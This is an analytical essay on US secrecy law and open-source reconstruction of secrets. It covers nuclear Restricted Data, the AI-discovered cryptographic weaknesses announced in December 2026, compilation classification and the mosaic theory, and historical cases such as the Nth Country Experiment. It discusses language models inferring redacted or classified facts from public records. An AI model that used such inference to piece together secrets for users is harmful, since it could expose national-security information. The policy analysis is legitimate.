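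Just Security reports that neither of the two agencies responsible for export controls had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs. In July 2026 the law firm Paul Weiss still found no overarching set of federal AI regulations, only executive orders and directives, including some on export control.

Universities and defense contractors manage exports inside their own offices with technology control plans, which include staff screening, logs and limits on access. Just Security recommends these plans for AI companies whose foreign employees might get controlled answers from unreleased models. Such a plan would also help contain a nuclear answer, but it would not permit uncleared staff to have it.

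### Whether states can make their own rules

A federal statute can override state law, and if Congress has taken over a whole field, states can't legislate in it even if their rules don't conflict with federal ones. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may have taken over the field of nuclear information, partly because it has no "savings clause" preserving state authority. One section does preserve states' power to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation, but it covers how regulatory duties are divided, not secrecy.

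Zhang and Henderson give the example of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers of the largest models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They think the nuclear part covered the kind of harm that Congress had already tried to prevent by banning the communication of Restricted Data.

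The overlap is only partial. The federal offense does not require harm, whereas liability under the bill depended on a catastrophe. A court could also strike down the nuclear provisions and leave the chemical and biological ones in place. A state law that required companies to test for nuclear secrets would be more vulnerable, because a company might be unable to report a successful result to the state without committing a federal crime.

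Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can reconstruct nuclear secrets with a chatbot, governments should perhaps concentrate on controlling later steps toward a weapon.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026 were discoveries rather than reconstructions. The companies said in a joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Researchers can check such a finding by working through the mathematics, so the companies could confirm that the weaknesses were real. An uncleared person who reconstructs a nuclear secret has no comparable way to check it.

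After telling the government, the companies consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not cite any law requiring these steps.

Anthropic had been more open about findings that posed less danger. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a newer signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. Five days before the December announcement, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption standards built to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers called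 the attack impractical. Anthropic seems to have decided what to publish based on practical consequences rather than subject.

The born-secret rule doesn't apply to these findings, because they are not nuclear data. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information about cryptology, but its ownership condition would exclude the companies' notes unless the companies did the work for the government or gave it control of the results. If the NSA had already found the same weaknesses, its file could be classified even though the companies' notes were not.

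Other laws apply more directly to private research, but with large gaps. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventions, but it works through patent applications, which companies need not file. Export controls could restrict sharing unpublished technical details with foreigners, including a company's own staff. Using them to prevent publication would invite a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s encryption case that Mark and Scher discuss, a federal district court agreed with a researcher that a licensing rule was a prior restraint on his work.

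Cooperation explains the companies' silence better than any of these laws does. Caputo and colleagues quote the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying the companies had committed in a "White House Accord" to act responsibly. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider effort to slow AI to "a secret regulatory regime".

The next reports suggested more pressure. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) described an instruction to stop, and *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI had cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The government may not need clear legal power to get a pause, since a request was enough to stop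 private research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s.

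## When harmless facts become secret in combination

Outside nuclear law, American officials rely on two forms of the idea that harmless facts can add up to a secret. Classification by compilation is a rule for marking documents that lets an official classify a collection of records even though each record is unclassified. The mosaic theory is an argument government lawyers make when someone sues for a record. They ask the judge to let the agency withhold harmless-looking information because a foreign intelligence service could combine it with other things it knows. Officials often treat the two as one subject. Training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals (2019), for example, put them under the heading "Compilation/Mosaic Theory".

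Classifying a compilation and making a mosaic argument require different evidence. An official who classifies a compilation has all the pieces and can show what they reveal together, while a lawyer who makes a mosaic argument may have only one piece and is predicting that someone else has the rest.

### The two-part test

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship." The association must meet the order's ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not otherwise reveal it. NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), also requires the items to have existed before anyone compiled them.

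Suppose the State Department has secretly agreed to host peace talks between two countries whose leaders publicly refuse to meet. Its offices hold three unclassified records: a booking for a lakeside hotel in October, a contract for interpreters in the two countries' languages, and a calendar showing that a well-known mediator will be away that week. A clerk preparing for a budget meeting copies all three onto one page. Anyone who reads the page can guess that the talks will happen, and where. An authorized official could classify the page because it belongs to the government, concerns foreign relations, and could do damage that the official can describe, since the leaders would cancel the talks if it got out.

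Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the interpreters' contract named both delegations, it would reveal the talks by itself. The page would then fail the second condition, and the official should have classified the contract. A page listing 300 unrelated hotel bookings would reveal no new relationship, despite its length. The order also forbids classification to prevent embarrassment, so the page could not be classified if the only likely harm were public ridicule of the hotel bill.

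The order covers only the government's own information, so the rule probably doesn't apply to a reporter who draws the same conclusion from the three records, or to a model's answer to a private user.

Inside the government, the difficulty is deciding who may apply the rule. According to its *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, issued a notice in 2017 on when a compilation needs an original classification decision and who must make it. The notice was still on ISOO's current list in November 2026. Most people who mark documents have no authority to make original decisions. They copy markings from existing documents or follow classification guides, which list the secrets in each program. Employees made 49 million of these derivative decisions in fiscal 2017, according to the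 Knight First Amendment Institute. Most of these employees can treat a combination as secret only if a guide already lists it.

In July 2008, the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions telling classifiers to "consider classification by compilation" whenever they updated a classification guide, because of the large volume of data on the Navy's networks and websites. In its report on the instructions, the Federation of American Scientists called the practice disputed and open to misuse, since it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

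The Navy's reason is sound, but it also shows why the job is hard. A thousand records make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. No one writing a classification guide can consider them all, so guides list only the combinations that classifiers happen to think of.

### Quist's objection

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the government's Oak Ridge nuclear site, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that officials should not classify a collection of unclassified items if the compiler has added nothing of substance. He had in mind compilations that a clerk could make, such as a table of highway distances or a map of land ownership. If the government doesn't protect the items, an adversary can collect them and make the same compilation. Classifying the government's copy then costs money without keeping anything from the adversary, and it makes employees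 take other classification markings less seriously.

Quist knew that some collections expose secrets, but he thought this happened because an official had mistakenly left every piece unclassified. He relied on a principle in the Energy Department's guides, which forbid dividing classified nuclear information so finely that all its components are unclassified. If the picture on a jigsaw puzzle is secret, at least one key piece must be secret too. On this view, the State Department should classify the interpreters' contract, because classifying the clerk's page would still leave all three records where a spy could find them.

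For this remedy to work, the official who classifies the contract needs to know a lot. In a later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, published as a book chapter, Quist told classifiers to assume that every reader is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related information already released. Few officials know a subject that well. The records may also come from offices whose staff don't know about the talks, so nobody who could classify the contract knows that it matters. In that case the compilation rule still stops the department from releasing the assembled page, but not the individual pieces.

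Quist also objected to guides that protect any "substantially complete" list. He cited another writer's hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. Nobody could say how to mark a list of 23 locations, or of 499. An employee who picks a cutoff is making an original classification decision without the authority.

One of his arguments is much weaker. He assigned a damage score of 1 to the release of a Confidential item and 0 to the release of an unclassified one, and concluded that any number of unclassified items must also score zero. This assumes that damage is additive, which defenders of compilation deny. The hotel booking and the contract may do great harm when released together, even if neither does any alone.

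Quist wrote before the current test, Section 1.7(e), existed. He treated classification by association as a separate and legitimate practice. For example, an ordinary material can become secret when a document links it to a secret project. Section 1.7(e) requires an "additional association", so it already excludes the plain lists that bothered him most. It still differs from his view on the remedy, because it lets officials classify the whole compilation and he would have them classify only a piece of it.

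### Effort and skill

Defenders of the practice can reply that compiling public records takes time that an intelligence service's limited staff could spend on other work. Secrecy officials accept this reasoning for scientific data. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, they used 15 person-years of work as a guideline when considering what to declassify.

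Quist considered an exception for compilations that take substantial effort and rejected it. He argued that a clerk can sort public records without the expertise needed to produce scientific data. He added that copyright and trade-secret law mostly don't reward the labor of collecting facts either. The legal comparison is of limited help because those laws determine who may profit from a list, whereas classification is meant to delay an enemy. Even a few months' delay might justify classifying a compilation if the secret is about an event that will be over by then, such as a meeting.

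He treated skill differently because someone who picks the three reliable reports out of a hundred, or explains what is wrong with the others, adds information that none of the reports contained. Officials can classify that addition if it is sensitive on its own or when combined with the reports. The government made a similar claim about Howard Morland's article in the *Progressive* case.

An official compilation can also provide confirmation that an outsider's copy lacks. Quist's chapter quotes Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that a collection may become classified because it is complete for its purpose or represents an official evaluation. An AI model can supply the skill to list likely hotels for the peace talks, but it can't give readers the confirmation they would get from the State Department's own list.

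### The mosaic theory in court

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004), the act's first exemption brings the president's classification order into the statute. When someone sues over a record withheld under this exemption, a judge has to decide whether the agency properly classified it. The main evidence is usually a sworn statement from one of the agency's own officials.

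The courts first developed the mosaic reasoning outside FOIA. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court required a former CIA officer to submit his writing to the agency before publication. The judges wrote that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the scene, and they doubted that courts had that view.

The mosaic theory gets its name from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over government surveillance and wanted to know whether the NSA had intercepted their messages. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep sensitive evidence out of a lawsuit. The appeals court agreed that even a yes or no could help a foreign analyst work out which communications the agency monitored. It described intelligence work "in this age of computer technology" as closer to building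 a mosaic than to a "cloak and dagger affair".

Two early court rulings differed on whether the government could withhold a list of unclassified titles. The Defense Department published an index of its technical reports for several years, then began classifying it on the ground that the titles together revealed the direction of its research. In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a federal judge ordered the department to release every unclassified entry, and it released the whole index. Two years later, another judge let the National Security Council withhold a list of its policy studies, including the unclassified titles. A Council official had sworn that the full set would show foreign analysts which issues gravely worried the United States and how its government reacted to events. The list was in date order, and the judge left open the possibility of a later request for the titles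 in "scrambled" sequence. Quist thought the dates explained the ruling, because they revealed information that the titles did not.

In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter wanted the Army's ratings of the resources of its 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings, reasoning that different people could ask for one unit each and combine the answers. The Army replied that it would have noticed such a scheme very early. The appeals court sided with the Army, relying on generals who swore that it had always treated the ratings as classified. Right after refusing the request, the Army had also belatedly applied Quist's remedy by rewriting its regulation to classify each unit's ratings.

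The Supreme Court adopted the mosaic reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA research program on controlling human behavior. The agency relied on the National Security Act of 1947, which made its director responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. The Court held that the director could withhold the researchers' names. He could also withhold the institutions' names, because a knowledgeable observer might deduce from them who had done the work. The ruling gave the CIA a stronger position than the classification order did, because an agency relying on the 1947 act does not have to show that releasing each record would damage national security.

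Two years later, in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, an appeals court accepted the compilation theory for another set of Defense Department abstracts. But it sent the case back to the trial court to determine whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalog available at public libraries. The requesters eventually lost, but the appeals court had found a way to examine the government's claim without requiring judges to predict what a foreign analyst might do.

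After the attacks of September 11, 2001, agencies argued more often that harmless facts could become sensitive in combination. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), a divided appeals court let the government withhold the names of people it had detained in its investigation of the attacks. The majority accepted that a full list could show terrorist groups how the investigation was progressing. The government had relied on an exemption for law enforcement records, so the names didn't need to be classified.

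The federal appeals court in Chicago recently used the same "bits-and-pieces" rationale in ruling against a requester named Brodsky, according to the legal research service Casemine. Casemine says the Supreme Court's 2024 decision against deferring to agencies' readings of statutes did not help him, because an agency's sworn statement about a record concerns facts.

Judges have also used the idea against the government. According to Just Security, Justices Alito and Sotomayor have supported versions of it in police surveillance cases, where long monitoring can reveal much more about a person than any single observation.

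### Why the claims are hard to disprove

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, wrote the first detailed study of the mosaic theory. His *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) calls the theory "essentially valid" but criticizes how agencies and courts applied it after 2001. He found that agencies' claims were unfalsifiable, open to abuse and overbreadth, and in conflict with the purpose and text of FOIA. Contrary to precedent, he wanted judges to examine these claims more closely. Jaffer's *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) similarly distinguishes the theory as a fact about the world, which is uncontroversial, from the theory as a legal argument.

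These claims are hard to falsify. Suppose a citizen requests the laundry bill from the lakeside hotel a year after the talks. The State Department refuses, because a foreign service might combine the bill with other records and learn how the department hides such meetings. The citizen can't show that no such records exist. If the department releases the bill and nothing happens, it can say that the foreign service hasn't yet found the other records it needs. The department could make the same argument about the hotel's flower order, or about almost any other record.

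An agency can reply that it often can't name the other pieces without disclosing them too. It also knows more than a judge about what foreign services are looking for, and it can't take a record back after a mistaken release. *Freedom of Information Act in Post-9/11 World* (2003) defended greater deference to the government on homeland security matters, provided the government made a reasonable attempt to separate what it could release. Judges may also inspect a withheld record in private, but reading it doesn't tell them what a foreign service could add to it.

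The best recent defense of the mosaic theory came from a former official criticizing the government. In February 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had sent the White House an unclassified email listing its recent hires by first name and last initial. Serving officials said they hoped the partial names would protect the employees. Fredman (2025) argued in *The 'Mosaic' Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries* that an adversary could use other data to complete the names. Fredman, who had spent 36 years at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that officers learn the mosaic principle on their first day.

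His argument is stronger than the one about the laundry bill because he identified the record, the kinds of data that could complete it and the secret the combination would expose. A judge could test each step. But the episode also supports Pozen's worry about selective use, since serving officials were playing down a risk that agencies routinely ask judges to accept on their word.

### What cheap machine synthesis changes

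When the judges in *Halkin* wrote about computers, combining thousands of documents still took many analysts. A language model can do the work with much less labor, which makes the government's prediction more believable. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024), a former chair of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, expects models to be good at inferring what lies behind redactions (the passages that officials black out) because they can detect faint patterns that people miss. He also expects them to let a few analysts cover far more documents. He notes that a foreign intelligence service would gain even if most of a model's guesses were wrong, provided its analysts checked the promising ones. Klein gave reasons for his forecast but no measurements, and researchers who measure AI inference openly have to use facts that are safe to know.

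The same technology can make it pointless to withhold one more record. Suppose there are five independent routes to working out a secret, and an agency can close one by withholding a record. If a human team has a 10 percent chance of finding each route, closing one cuts its overall chance of success from 41 percent to 34 percent. For a machine with a 90 percent chance of finding each, the overall chance falls only from 99.999 percent to 99.99 percent, so the agency keeps a record from the public for almost no gain in secrecy.

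If there is only one route, the result is the opposite. Withholding the record then cuts the human team's chance from 10 percent to zero and the machine's from 90 percent to zero, a reduction nine times as large. Real routes overlap and nobody knows the true percentages, but knowing what else is public matters more when the reader is more capable. An agency that cites AI as a reason for secrecy should therefore have to show that the other routes are closed. The appeals court wanted to know something similar about the library catalog in 1987.

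AI also strengthens Quist's objection by making synthesis easier. The defense based on effort is much weaker if a machine can do a clerk's sorting in an afternoon. His exception for skill is also weaker, because an adversary with a good enough model can supply the expert judgment itself. But his remedy would now require more secrecy about individual facts. He told classifiers to imagine an expert who has read everything already released. That reader used to be a useful fiction, but a model trained on most of the public record comes much closer to it. A classifier who followed his advice might now classify fewer compilations and many more of the records that go into them.

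That works only for records the government hasn't yet released. Under the Obama administration's order, officials can reclassify something they properly declassified and released only if, among other conditions, they can recover it without drawing undue attention to it. They could perhaps do that with a few paper copies in an archive, but hardly with text that companies have already used to train models. Klein adds that a release that is safe against today's models may not be safe against next year's, so officials have to consider what future models could do with a record.

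Meanwhile, the US government is using AI to release more records. The State Department trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and, by Klein's account, has used them to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. This could make more information available to combine just as combining it gets easier. Klein still rejects a dramatic cut in disclosure as "deeply misguided", arguing that public trust in the intelligence agencies depends on disclosure. He prefers to make redactions less informative. Two Canadian oversight bodies, for example, replace secret passages with short descriptions in brackets, so readers can't tell how long the original was.

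He also wants agencies to test proposed releases against language models before publishing them. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, makes a similar recommendation in her graduate thesis, *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*. According to Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, Simmons proposes that agencies use AI tools to assess the risk before each release. Because requesters don't have to explain their purpose, she worries that they can gather large sets of data through separate requests and use AI to combine them. The judge in the *Taylor* case had described the same method, without the AI, as a reason to release the Army's ratings at once.

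Such tests would partly answer Pozen's objection, because an agency could privately show a judge what a model had inferred instead of asking the judge to imagine what an analyst might infer. Even if the model succeeded, it might have been able to reach the same answer without the disputed record. A failure would offer little reassurance, since a foreign intelligence service may have a better model or stolen documents to combine with the public ones.

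ISOO's March notice on using AI with sensitive information (ISOO, 2026) doesn't mention compilation. It forbids agency staff to enter classified or controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material below the level of a secret, into internet-connected AI systems or others without the right accreditation. If the hotel booking, the contract and the calendar were not controlled, an employee could paste all three into a commercial chatbot and still comply with the notice. The chatbot might then produce the page that an official would want to classify.

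The Department of Defense's training course *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026* teaches staff that unclassified information may become classified when aggregated. The department's *DoDM 5200.45* (2025), for officials who decide what to classify, has separate entries on analyzing associations and on analyzing the "ability to protect" information. Quist thought officials neglected the second consideration, and AI makes it harder to judge.

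Even a careful official may have trouble finding something to mark. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) argues that the rules for intelligence collection assume information moves in separate, traceable units that staff can tag and delete, and that AI systems have made this assumption false. Section 1.7(e) rests on a similar assumption, since it covers items and a compilation of them. A trained model does not store the booking, the contract and the calendar together in a folder, and the connection between them may not be written down until somebody asks for it.

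## People who reconstructed secrets from open sources

Judges who accepted the mosaic theory had to imagine what a capable reader could piece together, but at least twice during the Cold War, American agencies recruited such readers to try it. A few young physicists designed a nuclear weapon without using classified information, and a group of academics at Yale described the US armed forces from printed sources. The other well-known cases are a short story, a student paper and a dissertation. They were less systematic and became famous mainly because they alarmed people.

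### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts wrote of an "Nth country problem", meaning that an unknown number of others might follow. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed weapons for the government, wanted to know how hard it would be for another country to build a nuclear weapon. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory asked what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do with unclassified technology alone.

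The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has assembled the documents the government has released about this work. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently earned physics doctorates, began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. Their managers had planned on one year, but Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, but nobody built or exploded a device.

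The physicists had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, a term the rules did not define. A few such weapons were supposed to give a small country real influence over its foreign relations. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help, including time on the laboratory's computers, but they had to conscientiously avoid classified information. An informal committee supervised them, and they could communicate with it only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the summary report, later explained that the managers wanted to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

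The physicists all held Q clearances, because any weapon design they produced would automatically be classified. The experiment therefore relied on them not to consult the classified weapon information in their building. They recorded what they had known about weapons beforehand and listed possible security leaks they had noticed in the laboratory and in print. That list could help a judge separate what they reconstructed from what they learned through leaks, but Energy Department reviewers have blacked out its substance.

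Dobson and Selden spent months briefing officials at the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere, and learned whether their design would have worked only after their final briefing at Livermore. By Dobson's account, Frank told them that the weapon "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. This best-known verdict on the experiment relies on Dobson's memory of the conversation, which he described to journalists decades later.

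Outsiders can do little to check that verdict using the released summary report. The National Security Archive says the experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, but reviewers removed the report's major conclusions, its bibliography and most of the design. In the surviving text, the physicists call their final design "credible without a test". Frank told audiences at the time that everything about the experiment was secret except that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded. When a member of the public later requested a report on the experiment, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now runs the American weapons program, located it but said that declassification would take a long time. The correspondence is on MuckRock, a website that publishes records requests.

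Someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, and Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and he placed all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, which scientists in the Second World War had not been sure of.

Three years is a poor estimate of how long a government would need. The physicists chose the harder of two approaches, partly because they found it more interesting, and wrote that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, noted that a government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem. The laboratory tested only one team, so the experiment cannot show how often other teams would succeed.

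### The Yale Report

Thirteen years earlier the CIA had commissioned a broader search of public sources to help it estimate what the Soviet Union intended to do. Sherman Kent recalls in *The Yale Report*, an article the agency kept secret until 1994, that military officers were reluctant to discuss Soviet intentions. Kent worked in the Office of National Estimates, which needed the officers' agreement on its forecasts. Its director, William Langer, thought that estimating Soviet intentions required knowing how American forces looked from Moscow. In June 1951 he asked for an imaginary Soviet estimate of those forces as of September 1. He wanted outsiders to write it without classified material, to show how much the Soviets could learn with very little effort.

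William Dunham, a historian, supervised the Yale project. His 15 recruits came from seven departments, including classics, biology and physics, though people often remember the project as the work of historians. A few had served in naval intelligence. Using only printed public sources, they spent 99 person-weeks over one summer producing 627 pages on the organization, equipment and location of American forces. Kent confirms that they correctly worked out the role of one naval unit, which the Navy had classified as secret.

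Accounts of the report's accuracy go back to a conversation at a reception, where General Walter Bedell Smith, the head of the CIA, asked Kent how the work was going. Nobody had graded the study, and Kent had only gone over its conclusions quickly with one of the researchers. He guessed that public sources contained enough to piece together an almost complete picture of the forces, and that the study was "probably about 90 percent correct".

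President Truman apparently heard about this from Smith. At a press conference on October 4, 1951, he said that Yale had found "95 percent of all of our information was public property". A few minutes later he said newspapers and magazines had revealed 95 percent of the country's *secret* information. But Kent's guess was about how much of the report was true. A report with 90 correct statements out of 100 is 90 percent correct, but if the government holds 1,000 secrets, the report cannot have exposed more than 9 percent of them.

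Kent writes that officials had formally or informally declassified practically all of the material, and that most of it came from official and semi-official releases, so most of the correct statements were not reconstructions. Within the military, he says, senior officials disclosed facts to Congress, allies and the press when they thought it useful, while their subordinates kept treating the same facts as secret because nobody had told them to stop. A grader who relied on classification markings would have credited the Yale team with exposing facts that a cabinet secretary had already announced.

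The team tried to reconstruct one closely guarded secret, the number of American atomic bombs. A physicist with no background in weapons work gave a preferred figure and a range whose top was four times its bottom. The few people who knew the right number could not tell Kent how close the estimate was. About twenty years later, one of them got permission to comment. He found that the estimate was too high and that the physicist could have avoided the error by using two pieces of public information he had missed. One of these was public only because a Soviet agent had obtained it and a Canadian inquiry into the spy ring had then printed it, so an estimate that used it would have rested partly on a leak.

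Kent thought that someone with those two facts and more expertise could have worked out the number precisely, and that the Soviets very probably had. He also thought a much larger study, with dozens of specialists and no tight deadline, would find many true secrets in public sources. He may have been right, but nobody is known to have run such a study.

The report had more effect on politics than on intelligence. On September 24 Truman had signed an order extending military-style secrecy rules to civilian agencies, and he told reporters that he "didn't sign the order until I got it", meaning the report. The press feared censorship, and the White House quickly issued a clarification. Yale called the details confidential, and the CIA declined to comment. Smith then let the head of each intelligence service have one copy. Kent judged that the order did little to stop disclosures and that the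 Yale team could have written the same report under it. A new order replaced it after two years.

### Cartmill's story

In March 1944, while the United States was secretly building an atomic bomb, the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about such a weapon. In June 1943 the government's censorship office had asked thousands of publications and radio stations not to mention atomic fission and related subjects, according to a book excerpt on the history website Bunk. On March 8, 1944, a counter-intelligence officer visited the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, according to Flying Cars and Food Pills, a website about past visions of the future.

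Campbell gave the officer Cartmill's address in Manhattan Beach, California, which shared part of its name with the Manhattan Project, the bomb program. According to the novelist Robert Silverberg, quoted in Boing Boing's *Science fiction writers implicated in vast A-bomb conspiracy, 1944* (2008), the coincidence seemed too obvious to overlook, and the officer asked colleagues in California to put Cartmill under surveillance.

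Investigators wanted to know whether someone inside the project had talked. Cartmill told them that he had taken most of the technical material from Campbell's letters and the rest from general knowledge, according to a 1984 article by Albert Berger quoted by The Lyncean Group, a science discussion group. Both men were cleared, The Vintage News (2021) reports. The magazine kept printing atomic stories, and by April 1946 a fan magazine, the Scientifictionist, was explaining that Campbell had persuaded the Army that suppressing them would alert the enemy. The argument is sound, because a sudden silence would have been informative, but the story also flattered Campbell, who may well have been its source.

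Boing Boing calls Cartmill's description of the bomb eerily accurate, but the investigation is poor evidence of that. Officers looking for a leak would have had to follow up a story with the right subject and vocabulary even if its bomb could never have worked. Berger, quoted in The Vintage News, said officials had other reasons for concern, since such stories might cause "unwanted public speculation" or help people who worked on one compartment of a secret program understand the rest. A story with incorrect details could have either effect.

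Before "Deadline", the same magazine had published a 1941 story by Robert Heinlein about a secret American project to build an atomic weapon. Cartmill's story drew few good reviews, and he disliked it too. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Cartmill, Cleve*, fans were nevertheless enormously proud of his prediction and cited the story as a prime example of the genre's ability to foresee the future.

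### Phillips's paper

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, set out to show that anyone could design an atomic bomb from public information. He hoped this would persuade the government to guard bomb materials more carefully. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, agreed to supervise him on the condition that Dyson would give him no classified information. Phillips submitted the paper in May and got an A.

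The publicity began when a fellow student told a local reporter. Newspapers across the country picked up the story and called Phillips the "A-Bomb Kid", and some implied that he had built a bomb. Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, that the French and the Pakistanis telephoned to ask for a copy, and that Phillips politely refused.

In Time's more dramatic version, the paper "had to be classified by the Federal Government" and Pakistani agents tried to kidnap its author. The kidnapping story looks like an exaggeration of what happened in February 1977, when someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design and Phillips reported it to the FBI. Two senators later raised the incident on the Senate floor.

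The claim that the paper was classified also seems to be wrong, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. Neither the FBI nor any other government agency seized it. Dyson withdrew it from circulation himself, which may be how the rumor started. There is no sign that any official made a decision to classify it, like the one the Secretary of Energy made about parts of the SILEX laser process in 2001. Under the born-secret doctrine, however, any part of the paper that counted as Restricted Data was classified automatically.

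It is also unclear what the paper proved. Lange writes that Phillips had to guess at one part of the design. Phillips also got some of his information by misleading people about who he was, so unlike the Livermore physicists, he did not rely only on published sources. Dyson later wrote that the sketch was so rough that it was meaningless to ask whether it would explode. He was frightened by how quickly and easily a 20-year-old had collected the information. An adviser could give the paper an A for that research, so the grade does not show that the design would have worked.

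### Gorman's map

Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used public material to map the fiber-optic networks that connect American businesses. He wanted to find the points where a failure would do the most damage. The subject attracted little interest until the attacks of September 11, 2001. When *The Washington Post* wrote about the dissertation in July 2003, Richard Clarke, who had recently left his job as White House cybersecurity adviser, told the paper that Gorman should hand it in, collect his grade and burn it. Gorman finished his doctorate and later founded a mapping company.

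Gorman's map differs from the other cases because private companies owned most of the networks. Each company knew where its own cables ran, but possibly nobody, even in government, had seen them all together. If so, he discovered something rather than reconstructing a secret. Clarke's remark was a judgment about the danger of publishing the map, and he could have made it without checking the map against the companies' records.

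### What the judges knew

At Livermore, managers kept the committee's reactions from the physicists because even a facial expression can reveal an answer. For Cartmill, Phillips and Gorman, most of the evidence that they had found anything comes from how officials reacted. An official's alarm is some evidence that a text is accurate, but much weaker evidence than a grade of its accuracy, because officials also have reasons to react to texts that are wrong.

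In a hypothetical case, one alarming text in ten is accurate, and officials react to 80 percent of the accurate texts and 40 percent of the others. Of 100 such texts, they would react to eight that were accurate and 36 that were not. Knowing only that officials had reacted would therefore raise the chance that a text was accurate from 10 percent to 18 percent, far below the near-certainty with which people retell such stories.

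The Livermore judges were in a much better position, because Frank had designed weapons himself and could compare the physicists' work with what he knew. NNSA's testing of AI models resembles this arrangement. But Frank and his colleagues were judging their own laboratory's project, and reviewers have kept their reasoning secret, so outsiders must trust their competence and candor. Their verdict is still the strongest in this group of cases, because they knew how real weapons behaved and the managers had set the rules before the work began.

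The two planned studies also involve different kinds of problem. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) quotes a 1946 Senate report that called atomic secrets largely "secrets of nature", which careful readers anywhere could discover. A team designing a weapon can test its ideas against published physics, and any design that would work is a success, even if it differs from every weapon in the arsenal. The number of bombs in the stockpile depends on government decisions, so there is only one right answer, and physics can narrow the range of possible answers without determining which is correct.

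Success at Livermore is therefore weak evidence that people can recover a particular hidden fact, such as a number, a name or a date. The best test among these cases is the Yale physicist's stockpile estimate, which someone who knew the answer eventually checked and found to be wrong.

### The attempts nobody recorded

These cases come from a much larger number of attempts, most of which left no trace. Flying Cars and Food Pills estimates that hundreds and possibly thousands of articles, books, comic strips, films and radio programs dealt with sensational uses of atomic power over about a quarter of a century. If 1,000 writers each had a one-in-500 chance of describing a secret project closely enough to worry an investigator, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one would do so, and people would remember that writer as a prophet and forget the others.

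Several of the people who reconstructed nuclear information also set out to prove that secrecy was futile, as Howard Morland did with his article for *The Progressive*. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012), published in *Physics Today*, describes an earlier group, nine young physicists in Pennsylvania who prepared a manuscript on atomic energy soon after World War II. None was an expert in the topics he presented, and Wellerstein explains that this was the point. People with this aim can publish a successful reconstruction as proof, but they are unlikely to publicize a failed one.

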